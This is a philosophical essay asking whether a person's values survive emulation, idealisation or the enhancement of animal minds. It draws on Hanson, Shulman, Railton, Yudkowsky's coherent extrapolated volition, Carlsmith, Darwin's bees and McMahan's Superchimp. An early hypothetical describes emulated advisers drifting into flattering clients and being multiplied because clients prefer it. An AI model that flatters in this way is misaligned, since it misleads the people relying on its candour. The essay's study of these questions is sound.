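If engineers can restart Joan once, they can also run a million copies of her. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which emulations do almost all the work, and argues that they would stay recognisably human. They would still fall in love, gossip and compete for status. His main reason is that engineers could copy brains long before they understood them, so they would find only modest improvements. Competition would mostly select among the people who had been scanned, and he expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive humans. Because emulations would be poor and hard-working, he thinks their values would shift, but only within the human range, and would resemble those of traditional farmers more than those of people in rich countries today.

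In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members are willing to be deleted whenever that serves the group. Copies of one emulation start with the same values, so they have unusual reason to trust one another. A group could test its members' loyalty, save the state of those who passed, and restart them from that state before their values had time to drift. Any ability to edit emulations would add to the competitive pressure. Shulman thinks superorganisms might override human values, but might also make it easier to solve problems that require worldwide cooperation.

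The two disagree less about Joan's first emulation than about its distant successors. Hanson's argument from ignorance is strong at the start, because the first emulations would be made by copying brains without understanding them. It weakens over time, because researchers could repeatedly stop an emulation, change one thing and run it again, which nobody can do with a living brain. Hanson himself limits most of his forecasts to an early period that might last only a year or two of calendar time.

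Selection can change which values are common among copies even if nobody edits them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of Joan as medical advisers, and one has drifted into telling clients what they want to hear. Clients like it, so the company doubles the number of copies of that version every week and keeps the number of others the same. After ten weeks there are 1,024 flatterers and 999 candid Joans. The candid ones still have her values, but a client who asks for Joan is now slightly more likely to get a flatterer.

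## Whether an idealised version of a person would keep the person's values

Idealisation changes a mind on purpose, whereas copies of Joan may drift from her values by accident. Philosophers who recommend idealisation point out that people often want things because they are ignorant or confused. Joan, for example, wants to give to a flood charity because she doesn't know that it wastes her money. Telling her about the waste would not change her values.

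Some corrections go further. The philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) explains as roughly criticising and correcting the desire as far as facts and logic allow. In one of Brandt's examples, a Harvard professor is offered a job in Los Angeles, which he would prefer if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, observes that the therapy might well extinguish this aversion. Joan could lose her love of the marsh in the same way. Her love doesn't rest on a false belief, but if she had to picture every other marsh in the world as vividly as her own, she might stop feeling that hers was special. So it matters whether idealisation only corrects Joan's beliefs about how to get what she values, or also changes what she values for its own sake.

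### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton gave the best-known account of this kind in 1986, in a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) reproduces. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full knowledge of her own body, mind, history and circumstances. She becomes A+, who also makes no mistakes about how to achieve her ends. For Railton, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's situation.

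Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, not what A+ wants for herself, because A+ no longer needs some of the things that A needs. Joan-plus already knows what is in Alan's latest letter, so she doesn't want to open it, but she would want Joan to. A theory that ignored this difference would imply that Joan has no reason to read the letter. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would upset his stomach, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want something easier to digest.

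On this account, what is good for Joan may not be good for Alan. But Metapsychology's review of Railton's essay collection *Facts, Values, and Norms* stresses that Joan's good is still real, because facts about her own dispositions determine what Joan-plus would want for her.

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a similar account of reasons for action, rather than of a person's good. Smith thinks that a person has reason to do whatever a fully rational version of them would want them to do in their actual circumstances. Being fully rational requires having the facts and also making one's desires more coherent and unified, which can add or remove desires for things wanted for their own sake. Smith believes that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any circumstances, and he finds some encouragement in moral disputes that argument has largely settled, such as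 the one over slavery.

Railton's account doesn't require this agreement, so Joan-plus could love marshes while her neighbour's idealised self loved motor racing. Smith can allow for differences in taste by treating them as part of a person's circumstances, so that all rational people might agree that someone fond of marshes should protect one. But if Smith is right and fully rational people would give up Joan's rule about telling patients the truth, the fully rational Joan would give it up too, because her idealised values would depend more on reason than on anything particular to her.

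### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what programmers should tell a superintelligent machine to do, given that any list of moral principles they wrote would contain mistakes. He proposed idealising all of humanity at once, with the machine beginning by working out what humanity would want under better conditions.

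Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which he wants box B. To work out Fred's volition, the machine would start from a readout of his brain or an approximate model of his mind, and predict what he would want after certain changes. The aim is to find what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think more quickly, had matured together and "were more the people we wished we were".

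Knowing more corrects Fred's mistake about the boxes. Thinking faster includes thinking better, as when another week's thought would show him a simpler way to reach a banana. A more ambitious change makes Fred more like the person he hopes to become. Suppose he has decided to kill a man called Steve because he hates him, though he says it's because Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition. Finally, the machine has to predict how people would affect one another, since nobody develops values in isolation.

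Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how much to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are. *Muddle* is how much they contradict one another, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but he might find the wishes he would have after a million years of growth incomprehensible.

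When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the machine would consider how strong and clear each preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the machine should leave the options open. If humanity wants nothing coherent, the machine should fail safely rather than force an answer. By the end of the paper, Yudkowsky had come to treat his rules for weighing preferences as only guesses about a pleasant way to live, because the machine's first job would be to find out what humanity wanted to replace it with.

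Yudkowsky gives two reasons to hope for agreement. The first is that many disputes rest on mistakes that knowledge or better thinking would remove, and the second is that hatreds between groups tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. The first is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to people who agree about the facts and still want different things. He admits that 80% of humanity might coherently want to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to rule this out with a list of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality, but he considers appointing a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the machine off.

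Joan's values could therefore be lost in two ways. Her extrapolated self might stop caring about candour, or it might still care but be outweighed by everyone else's extrapolated selves.

### What idealising is for

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch questions the practice of idealising a person's desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, quotes his analogy with a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks the time better. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch would be as right as any other. Railton and others think that a person's desires *make* things good for her, so Enoch asks why they appeal to her idealised desires instead of her actual ones. They could say that idealised desires give more plausible answers, but then they seem to be adjusting the theory to fit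 answers they already had.

Sobel replies that full information is meant to give a person an accurate forecast of what each option would be like. He compares it with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, and they can do this without knowing which flavour she will choose. Someone who wants a thing because she has a false picture of it doesn't, in a sense, want the thing as it really is. Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

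Sobel's defence seems to justify giving the idealised person more information. We can see why someone should taste an ice cream before judging it, even without an independent standard of good ice cream. But the defence supports only changes that improve the forecast. It doesn't explain why an idealised Joan should have more sympathy, more coherent desires or less hatred, since a hateful person can forecast accurately. Smith and Yudkowsky need a different justification for those changes. Yudkowsky can offer one more easily, because he denies that a coherent extrapolated volition has any moral authority. He recommends it to programmers as a fair way to avoid imposing their own values on everyone else.

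### Comparing every possible life

Sobel had earlier criticised these theories himself, arguing in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no adviser could have the information they require. To choose among all the lives Joan might lead, Joan-plus has to know what each would be like for the woman living it. *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways she might find out.

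Joan-plus might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but the memories would spoil some of the experiences. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which can't be the same for someone who remembers a thousand others. Similarly, if one of Joan's possible lives was in a village whose people knew nothing of the outside world, Joan-plus couldn't experience their contentment while remembering Paris. Or she might forget each life before starting the next. She would then have each experience as Joan would have had it, but her judgements might differ from life to life, and she would need some way to decide which to trust.

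*Against utilitarianism* also collects several replies. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time, using points to deal with ties and inconsistencies, and accepts that the ranking will be rough, like people's rankings of ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can assess a life without taking the point of view of the person living it. One reader of the post suggests that if well-informed versions of a person would disagree about which of two lives to recommend, neither life is better for her.

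A rough ranking is enough for easy cases. Another reader compares a day spent with a good book to a day spent being attacked by baboons, and anyone can choose between those without forgetting anything. A rough ranking is less useful to Joan when she is deciding, at 59, whether to join the religious order. The nun might find the nurse's life shallow, and the nurse might find the nun's empty. Joan-plus has to combine their verdicts by some rule that neither gave her.

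Idealisation may also remove limits that help shape what people can value. Joan is patient with Alan partly because she knows that neither of them will live for ever. A mind with endless time and perfect memory might fully understand her patience and still be unable to feel it.

### Knowing someone's values and sharing them

Rosati (1995) calls theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and questions the adviser's authority. A person's character affects how she takes in information. If Joan-plus keeps Joan's bluntness and impatience, she may be unable to appreciate some of the lives she has to judge. If she loses those traits, she has a different character, and Joan can ask why this woman's wishes should settle what is good for Joan.

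Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates the worry with a labourer who has little education. His fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems, but that hardly shows that a life of proving theorems would be good for the labourer. Railton avoids this version of the problem by asking what the informed self would want *for* the labourer, but the informed self's altered character still shapes that wish. Shemmer therefore argues that the informed self can't reasonably want the labourer to want something if that wish depends on changes in his own desires that he couldn't justify to the labourer. This limit would give Joan some protection against an adviser who had become a stranger to her, but the adviser would have to set aside anything she had learned and couldn't explain.

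Rosati's objection is easier to assess if we distinguish an adviser who shares Joan's values from one who only knows them. Alan can predict what his sister would say about hiding a diagnosis, but he hides one anyway. A travel agent who hates beaches can still book a good beach holiday. When Joan only wants to know how to achieve what she values, an adviser who knows her values and reports honestly is good enough.

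But Railton's test concerns what the adviser would want for Joan, and knowing what someone values doesn't make anyone want it for her. A confidence trickster may know his victim's values very well. Sobel suggested that an idealised self might find the actual person so pitiful that it wished her dead. *Against utilitarianism* dismisses this as projecting human feelings onto the adviser. The reaction may be unlikely, but full information doesn't rule it out. Joan-plus also has to care about Joan, and a theorist who adds this requirement gives her a motive as well as information.

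A different problem for an adviser who shares Joan's values is that some of them conflict. Joan values both candour and kindness, and perhaps nothing about her determines which should take priority at every bedside. An adviser who only knows her values can truthfully report that she is torn, but one who shares them has to decide for herself, and may then want something that Joan has never decided to want.

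### Two books in either order

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that there is a single right way to idealise someone. He imagines a robot that wants only paperclips and stores this goal in one part of its program. Engineers could make the robot cleverer, leave that part alone, and know that its values had not changed. But they could also read the goal directly, so they would have no need to idealise the robot. A person has no such separate part, because their beliefs, habits and feelings are tangled together. Idealisation is supposed to turn these into coherent values, but nobody can check the result against a record of what the person really valued already.

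The result may also depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose two copies of Joan read the same two books, one defending candour with the dying and the other defending kindness. Let *w* be the weight she gives candour when the two conflict, so that kindness gets 1 − *w*. Both copies start with *w* = 0.5. Each book moves a reader more if she already has some sympathy with it:

after the book on candour, *w*(new) = 1 − (1 − *w*)²
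after the book on kindness, *w*(new) = *w*²

The copy who starts with candour goes from 0.5 to 0.75, and the book on kindness then brings her down to about 0.56. The copy who starts with kindness goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and then up to about 0.44. Both women now know everything in both books, but in a hard case the first would tell the truth and the second would lie. Rereading widens the gap. After each has read both books five times, keeping to her original order, they are at about 0.98 and 0.02.

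I invented these rules, and a defender of idealisation will say that being easily persuaded by books that suit her existing views is a bias an ideal reader wouldn't have. Suppose instead that each book moves her halfway to its own view, whatever she thought before. The copy who reads about candour first now ends at 0.375 and the other at 0.625, so their positions are reversed. Averaging the two reading orders gives 0.5 under either rule, which leaves Joan as undecided as she was before she read anything. If the books were about the date of a battle, we could find out which rule tends to get the date right. But if Joan's idealised attitudes are supposed to determine what is valuable for her, there is no independent answer to test the rules against.

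Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure for idealising a person. One is to rely on full information alone, but facts don't determine how to weigh simplicity against intuition, or candour against kindness. Another is to use whatever procedure the person now favours, but people can be torn about procedures too, and some would favour one that protected their present errors. The third is to use the procedure that the person's idealised self would favour, which is circular. Brainwashing, for example, can produce someone who thinks it showed her the truth. Carlsmith's milder example is an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn him into an egoist. He sees this change as corruption before reading the novel, but would see it as insight afterwards.

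Different procedures might still lead to the same values, and Carlsmith allows that even if they don't, the results might agree about a good deal. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake. Joan's idealised selves would probably all stop giving to the flood charity too, but they are much less likely to agree about the dying patient. Carlsmith concludes that a person should treat her idealised selves as advisers, and that she has to decide for herself which of them to listen to. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend could reject that self.

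### Endorsing the result in advance

To decide which of these selves to trust, Joan would like to know what it is like to be each of them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences make this impossible. They teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and they change what people care about. One of her examples is a chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love it, but they are vampires now, and you can't tell from their reports what it would be like for you or whether you should want to care about what vampires care about. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this.

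A thousand years of reflection would surely be a transformative experience. Joan can't work out beforehand how it would feel to have finished, and her idealised self's satisfaction is weak evidence, for the same reason as the vampires'. Critics of Paul reply that people can choose sensibly by looking at how such choices usually turn out for others. That may help prospective parents, but nobody has been idealised yet, and a high rate of satisfaction wouldn't show that people had kept their values. Paul suggests that someone can choose a transformative experience because she wants to discover who she will become. Joan could reasonably choose idealisation for that reason, but not if her aim was to protect what she cares about now.

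Joan might do better to endorse a procedure without knowing its result, as patients trust a surgeon. She could change in small steps and let each version of herself approve the next. But if each step kept 99% of what the previous version cared about, a hundred steps would keep only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), even though every version had approved the next. Joan could insist on approving the final result herself, but then she might reject it because of things she doesn't yet understand.

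Yudkowsky sees a drawback to such a veto. He thinks any good future would contain something that would horrify people today, just as America in 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. He says even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. So Joan's horror at her idealised self wouldn't prove that the process had gone wrong. But he also thinks people trying to help a friend shouldn't act on wishes the friend would reject after hearing the argument, because they are bad at predicting such wishes and too fond of interfering.

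As a compromise, he suggests that his machine trust distant selves more when they warn against something than when they recommend it. If our remote descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, we have a fairly good reason not to destroy all the cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill our lives with them. Joan could likewise let her idealised self stop her from selling the marsh, but refuse to drain it on that self's advice until she understood why. The rule works best when doing nothing is safe. It works less well when a dying patient asks a direct question, because silence would also be an answer.

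## Whether a non-human mind with human intelligence would behave as humans do

An idealised Joan would at least start from human values. The sanctuary chimpanzee would not, even if engineers made it as intelligent as she is. Charles Darwin considered a more extreme case in *The Descent of Man* (1871). Worker bees kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill their fertile daughters. If people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

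Darwin claims that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. But he adds that its conscience might approve of very different conduct, just as various animals seem to have a sense of beauty but admire quite different things. The historian Piers Hale writes in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* that Darwin was answering Alfred Russel Wallace, who had denied in 1869 that natural selection could explain the noblest parts of human morality.

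When Darwin writes of people "reared" like bees, he must mean under conditions that had lasted long enough to shape inherited instincts. A single generation of girls who grew up in a hive would surely not kill their brothers.

### How a bee could acquire a conscience

Darwin's explanation of conscience begins with social instincts, which make an animal enjoy company, feel some sympathy and help its companions. An animal with a more developed mind keeps recalling its past actions and motives. Hunger is strong but brief, and hard to recall vividly after a meal, whereas the social instinct is always present. An animal that ate while a companion starved will therefore look back with dissatisfaction. Once the animals can talk, they can tell one another how each should behave, and their sympathy makes them care what the others think. Habit then strengthens these tendencies.

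Suppose an animal's hunger has a strength of 10 for one hour, and its concern for the companion has a strength of 2 all day. When the food arrives, hunger is stronger, so the animal doesn't share. If it can remember the whole day, it compares 10 (10 × 1) with 48 (2 × 24) and wishes it had shared. Its better memory may lead it to act differently next time, even though it has gained no new desire. Engineers could change the chimpanzee's conduct in the same way by improving its memory.

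This mechanism doesn't guarantee that the lasting instinct will be kind. A grudge can outlast a moment of pity, and an animal with a good memory might then regret having shown mercy. It also isn't clear what a bee would regret. Workers usually turn on the drones when food runs short towards winter. If they felt a steady attachment to their brothers for the rest of the year, they might remember the killing with shame. Darwin can reply that opinion in the hive would favour the killing, because the bees' instincts evolved for the good of the community.

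Darwin makes that point about the bees' instincts in reply to the writer Frances Power Cobbe, who objected that his theory would reverse the principles of social duty and feared that human virtue would suffer if people believed it. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, *The Times* also condemned the theory for undermining the foundations of social order. Neither complaint is a reason to think the theory false.

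The philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a better objection. He felt sure that a superior bee would want "a milder solution" to the problem of population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. Darwin's examples show what intelligent people have done, but Sidgwick was predicting where further thought would lead them. Most societies have since come to condemn infanticide, which fits Sidgwick's prediction, although contraception has also made it easier to condemn.

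Darwin adds that social animals feel sympathy only for members of their own community. He describes an old male baboon that went back among dogs to rescue a young one, but also herds that gore a wounded companion to death. In *The Great Ape Project* (Cavalieri and Singer 1993), the primatologist Jane Goodall describes a similar mixture in wild chimpanzees. A grown daughter gathers food and shares it with her mother, who has a paralysed arm. A young male on patrol lingers at the edge of a neighbouring group's territory, apparently hoping for a fight. If Darwin is right, a more intelligent chimpanzee might be ashamed of neglecting its mother but untroubled about killing a member of a neighbouring group, as many humans have been.

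### Whether reason would change its mind

Darwin quotes Immanuel Kant's praise of duty, "before whom all appetites are dumb", and takes up Kant's question about where it comes from. Kant's own answer was reason. He thought the moral law binds every rational being, so it would bind a rational bee. Christine Korsgaard defended a modern version of this view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Applied to a worker and a drone who both have human intellects, her argument runs roughly as follows:

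1. A creature that can reflect on its urges has to decide whether an urge gives it a reason to act.
2. When the worker decides that one does, she treats her own choice as making a purpose worth pursuing. So she values herself as a being who can choose.
3. Her brother can also reflect and choose.
4. So she has to value him in the same way, and she can't do that while killing him for the hive's convenience.

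Step 4 is the hard one, because the worker might agree that her purposes give *her* reasons and his give *him* reasons, and see nothing inconsistent in acting only on hers. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so nobody can have reasons that count for her alone. But when a chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, that gives her no reason to let him. Reasons can be public in the sense that everyone can understand them, without everyone having to act on them.

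If the argument succeeded, it would limit what the worker could do to her brother, but it would not give her Joan's other values. She might respect him and still not care about marshes at all.

Moral realists have another reason to expect agreement. They think some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, and a clever enough bee might discover which, as it would discover that 7 is a prime number. Sidgwick thought careful reasoning shows that one individual's good is no more important, from the point of view of the universe, than another's. The realist also has to show that the bee would act on what it had discovered. Alan, for example, knows he ought to tell his wife her diagnosis, but he hides it from her. Some realists answer that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth has some motive to act on it, but an instinct as strong as the worker bee's could easily override a weak motive.

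### Whether values depend on their origins

Hume thought reason tells us what is true and how to get what we want, but only a passion can make us want anything. On this view, a bee that reasoned perfectly but had a bee's passions would become more efficient at getting rid of drones.

In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street used evolution to argue against moral realism. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, for instance by favouring ancestors who cared for their children. Street asks how that influence is related to the moral truths that realists believe in. If there is no relation, evolution could have led us to the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists say that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths, Street offers the simpler explanation that caring for children leaves more descendants, whether or not it is objectively good. She concludes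 that nothing is valuable independently of what creatures value.

One realist reply is that survival, or something that goes with it, really is good. Evolution pushed our ancestors towards valuing it, so their values came out roughly right without anyone having detected a moral truth. But this reply seems to work just as well for the bees. Killing drones helps a hive survive the winter, so if a link to survival makes human instincts roughly reliable, it makes the workers' instincts roughly reliable too. The realist then needs some other way to show that the bees are wrong.

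In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that natural selection seems unlikely to favour impartial concern for strangers, so reason better explains why some people accept it. Defenders of Street's view can reply that impartiality results when creatures with human sympathies try to be consistent. A bee that tried to be consistent would start from other sympathies, and might extend its concern to every hive but never to drones.

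Pain gives the realist a better example. If bees, chimpanzees and people can all suffer, each dislikes its own suffering, however different their instincts are. So an intelligent bee would have some idea of why a drone would rather not die painfully. But this limited agreement could come from a common feature of animal life, so moral truths aren't needed to explain it.

If values depend on origins, the altered chimpanzee should end up closer to Joan than the bee would, because chimpanzees and people had a common ancestor only several million years ago and both grow up slowly in the care of their mothers. If reason alone settles what matters, the starting point should make much less difference. A mixed view seems most plausible, because reasoning can remove mistakes and inconsistencies from a set of values but needs some values to begin with.

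In 2012 Nick Bostrom gave the most general version of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A Kantian may object that this definition leaves out the ability to see which ends are worth having. Bostrom can accept that a fully rational being would have that ability, because he claims only that a mind could be extremely good at planning without it. His thesis is hard to reject once we accept the definition, but for the same reason we can learn little from it about chimpanzees. An altered chimpanzee isn't at all likely to have a passion for counting sand just because some possible mind with human intelligence has one.

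### Good behaviour without shared values

Creatures with different values may still behave alike when they need one another. Suppose the altered chimpanzee and Joan repeatedly exchange favours. In each round, both gain 3 if both keep the bargain, and both gain 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5. Once either has cheated, neither keeps a bargain again. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round after each one, then

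expected gain from always keeping the bargain = 3 / (1 − *p*)
expected gain from cheating at once = 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*).

Keeping the bargain yields at least as many figs as cheating whenever *p* is 0.5 or more. At *p* = 0.9, keeping it yields 30 figs and cheating yields 14, while at *p* = 0.2 the yields are 3.75 and 5.25. So a chimpanzee that cared only about figs would be a reliable partner as long as it expected to keep dealing with Joan.

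Joan and the chimpanzee behave differently when they have nothing more to gain. Joan tells patients the truth even when they have a day to live and can do nothing for her in return. The chimpanzee might have no reason to do so. Drones are in an even worse position than the patients because they have no sting and do no work in the hive, so a worker who cared only about her own advantage would have little reason to bargain with them. To learn what an enhanced animal valued, we would therefore have to watch how it treated those who could neither reward nor punish it.

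### Tooley's kitten

Philosophers have mostly used enhanced animals to argue about moral status, meaning what we owe to a creature for its own sake. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, imagines a chemical that, injected into a kitten's brain, makes it grow into a cat with a brain like ours and all the psychological capabilities of an adult human being. He uses the case against the principle that a creature has a right to life now if it will normally develop the properties that give adults that right. His argument is:

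1. Cats that had grown up in this way would have as serious a right to life as we do.
2. It would not be seriously wrong to kill a newborn kitten instead of injecting it.
3. If starting a process and stopping it take equally little effort, have the same motive and have no other important effects, there is no moral difference between not starting it and stopping it before it finishes.
4. So it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten that somebody had injected by accident, as long as it had not yet developed those properties.
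5. A human fetus has the same potential as the injected kitten, so potential alone does not give it a right to life either.

Tooley expects opponents to dispute step 3, because many people think it worse to kill than to let die. He replies that killers usually have worse motives, and that killing is no worse when the motives are the same. An opponent could also say that a fetus's potential belongs to its nature, while the kitten gets its potential from an injection. Tooley thinks it can't matter when a creature acquired its potential, but the opponent may care where it came from.

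Tooley's argument depends on what the cat can do. He holds that a creature has a right to life only if it has the concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is one. He doesn't say what the cat wants, and doesn't need to, because a selfish person has as much right to life as a kind one.

The cat's values would depend mainly on how its new brain resembles ours. The chemical might build human emotional systems along with the capacity for language, and then the cat might well care about what people care about, but only because someone had put a human pattern into it. Or the chemical might add memory, planning and speech but leave the cat's drives alone. That cat could still enjoy letting a mouse go and catching it again, and could explain why. Tooley's argument works equally well with either cat.

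### McMahan's Superchimp

*Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (McMahan, 1996) describes a chimpanzee genetically engineered to think and feel at the level of a ten-year-old child. After some years, this "Superchimp" suffers brain damage that leaves it psychologically like any other chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among them.

McMahan rejects the view that a creature is badly off only if its life falls far short of what its species' normal capacities make possible. On that view, the damaged Superchimp is no worse off than its companions, but it seems clear to him that it is worse off, just as a person who suffered a comparable loss would be. He then imagines that Superchimps breed until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. The view he rejects implies that this would raise the norm for the species and so make the ordinary chimpanzees unfortunate, even though nothing had happened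 to them, which he finds absurd.

The example bears on moral status only indirectly. It suggests that a creature's species doesn't settle how well its life is going, or whether justice requires us to compensate it. Cavalieri and Singer go further and demand rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture for unenhanced great apes.

McMahan then tries measuring a life against the best capacities the individual has had, or had the native potential to develop. He thinks this account has serious problems of its own, but it implies that once the sanctuary chimpanzee can reason as Joan does, figs and grooming may no longer be enough for a good life, even if the chimpanzee still wants nothing else.

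### The same chimpanzee, and whose values

An animalist will say that the altered chimpanzee is the same one that came to the sanctuary, because the same organism has been alive throughout. McMahan's view of identity also makes it the same individual if enough of its brain has kept working. The case is less clear for a Superchimp that scientists engineer before conception. McMahan points out that some genetic changes would produce a different individual, in which case no earlier chimpanzee has had its values changed.

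The chimpanzee may have little self-interested reason to want the operation. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, argues that a creature has a weaker present interest in a future good if few psychological links connect it with whoever will enjoy that good. Enhancing an animal would break most of these links, so he concludes that there is no significant reason to do it for the animal's own sake. He leaves open whether it would be better impersonally, rather than for the animal, if a more intelligent life replaced a less intelligent one.

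Dvorsky (2006), in *All Together Now*, favours enhancing animals, though he accepts that an enhanced animal would barely resemble its former self and would in effect be a new person. He thinks continuous memory would still preserve a sense of self, much as it does for an adult looking back on her childhood. The comparison is fair for identity, but it gives less reason to expect the animal's values to last, because few adults still want what they wanted as young children.

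The altered chimpanzee could get its values from its old self, from the engineers or from whoever taught it to talk, and these sources would be hard to separate. Before the operation it wanted to displace the male above it, and afterwards it may want to win an election. This could be the old desire for rank with a better understanding of how to get it, or a new desire that only a creature with institutions can have. If it would happily give up politics to dominate a few males in an enclosure, the old desire has probably survived. If it wants people to think well of it after its death, it has gained a new desire, which may have come from the people around it.

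Making an animal more intelligent could change its values even if its emotions were left alone. An animal that can foresee next year has more to fear, and one that can imagine a neighbour's pain has more to pity or enjoy. Darwin's account of memory also implies that engineers could keep every instinct at its old strength and still change which instincts the animal usually acted on.

### Extrapolating what animals want

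Some people want to know what a more intelligent animal would want because they hope to act on its wishes. Yudkowsky's plan for a superintelligent machine is called coherent extrapolated volition. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret objects that it extrapolates only human wishes, and he proposes including those of all sentient beings.

Defenders of the original plan reply that if animals deserve consideration, idealised humans would want the machine to give it. Moret asks us to imagine a machine that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or of one company's chief executive. Perhaps those people would treat everyone else fairly after enough reflection, but nobody would want to depend on it. He thinks the risk is even greater for animals, because people tend to care less about those who are unlike them, and factory farming is evidence of how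 they treat animals when they have the power. He fears that if people spread life or simulated minds through space, they could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. He presents this as a strong reason for his proposal, though one that other considerations might outweigh.

Moret's comparison with excluding women shows how risky it is to make one group's protection depend on another group's future kindness. The comparison therefore doesn't rely only on the assumption that animals matter independently of what humans value, which a critic may object to.

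The extrapolation itself is a bigger problem for the proposal. Yudkowsky's Fred hopes to become a man who doesn't hate, and the machine can use that wish to decide how to improve him. As far as anyone knows, a chimpanzee has no wish to become a different kind of chimpanzee, so the machine would have to choose the improvements itself, and different choices could produce animals that wanted different things. Moret expects that extrapolated animals would favour intervening in nature to abolish suffering, unless they preferred that people make actual animals more intelligent. Prey might well agree. But if bees are sentient and Darwin is right about them, a hive of 20,000 workers and 500 drones would vote 40 to 1 for killing the drones.

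In easier cases, people can tell what an animal needs without imagining a more intelligent version of it. Roger Fouts (2004), in *Apes, Darwinian Continuity, and the Law*, describes Barney, a chimpanzee who lived alone in a cage at a game farm on Long Island and was in severe distress. It was clear from this that he needed company.

In a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2011), one contributor suggests that enhanced chimpanzees and bonobos could tell us more clearly what is good and bad for them. They could speak for themselves, but their testimony about ordinary chimpanzees would be less reliable, since they might remember being content in a sanctuary and now find the idea of living there unbearable.

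### Apes in human homes

Several psychologists have raised apes somewhat like human children, though nobody has given an ape human intelligence. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her alongside their baby son Donald for nine months. They treated the two as similarly as they could and tested both repeatedly. Gua learned to walk upright, eat with a spoon and kiss people after she had misbehaved, and at first she obeyed spoken requests better than Donald did. She never spoke, but Donald began to imitate the bark she made for food.

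Keith and Catherine Hayes ran the experiment for much longer. They raised Viki, a chimpanzee, from infancy in the late 1940s until she died at about seven, and tried hard to teach her to talk, shaping her lips with their hands. She learned to say rough versions of three or four words, including "mama" and "cup". When she sorted photographs of people and animals, she put her own picture with the people and her chimpanzee father's with the animals. This suggests that she saw herself as human, but she may only have been grouping familiar faces.

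Chimpanzees are poorly equipped for speech, so in 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching signs from American Sign Language to Washoe, a chimpanzee about ten months old. She lived in a trailer behind their house in Nevada, and her companions signed around her instead of talking. After four years she used about 130 signs. She later adopted an infant, Loulis, and for five years Fouts and his colleagues avoided nearly all signing around him. He still learned dozens of signs from Washoe and other chimpanzees.

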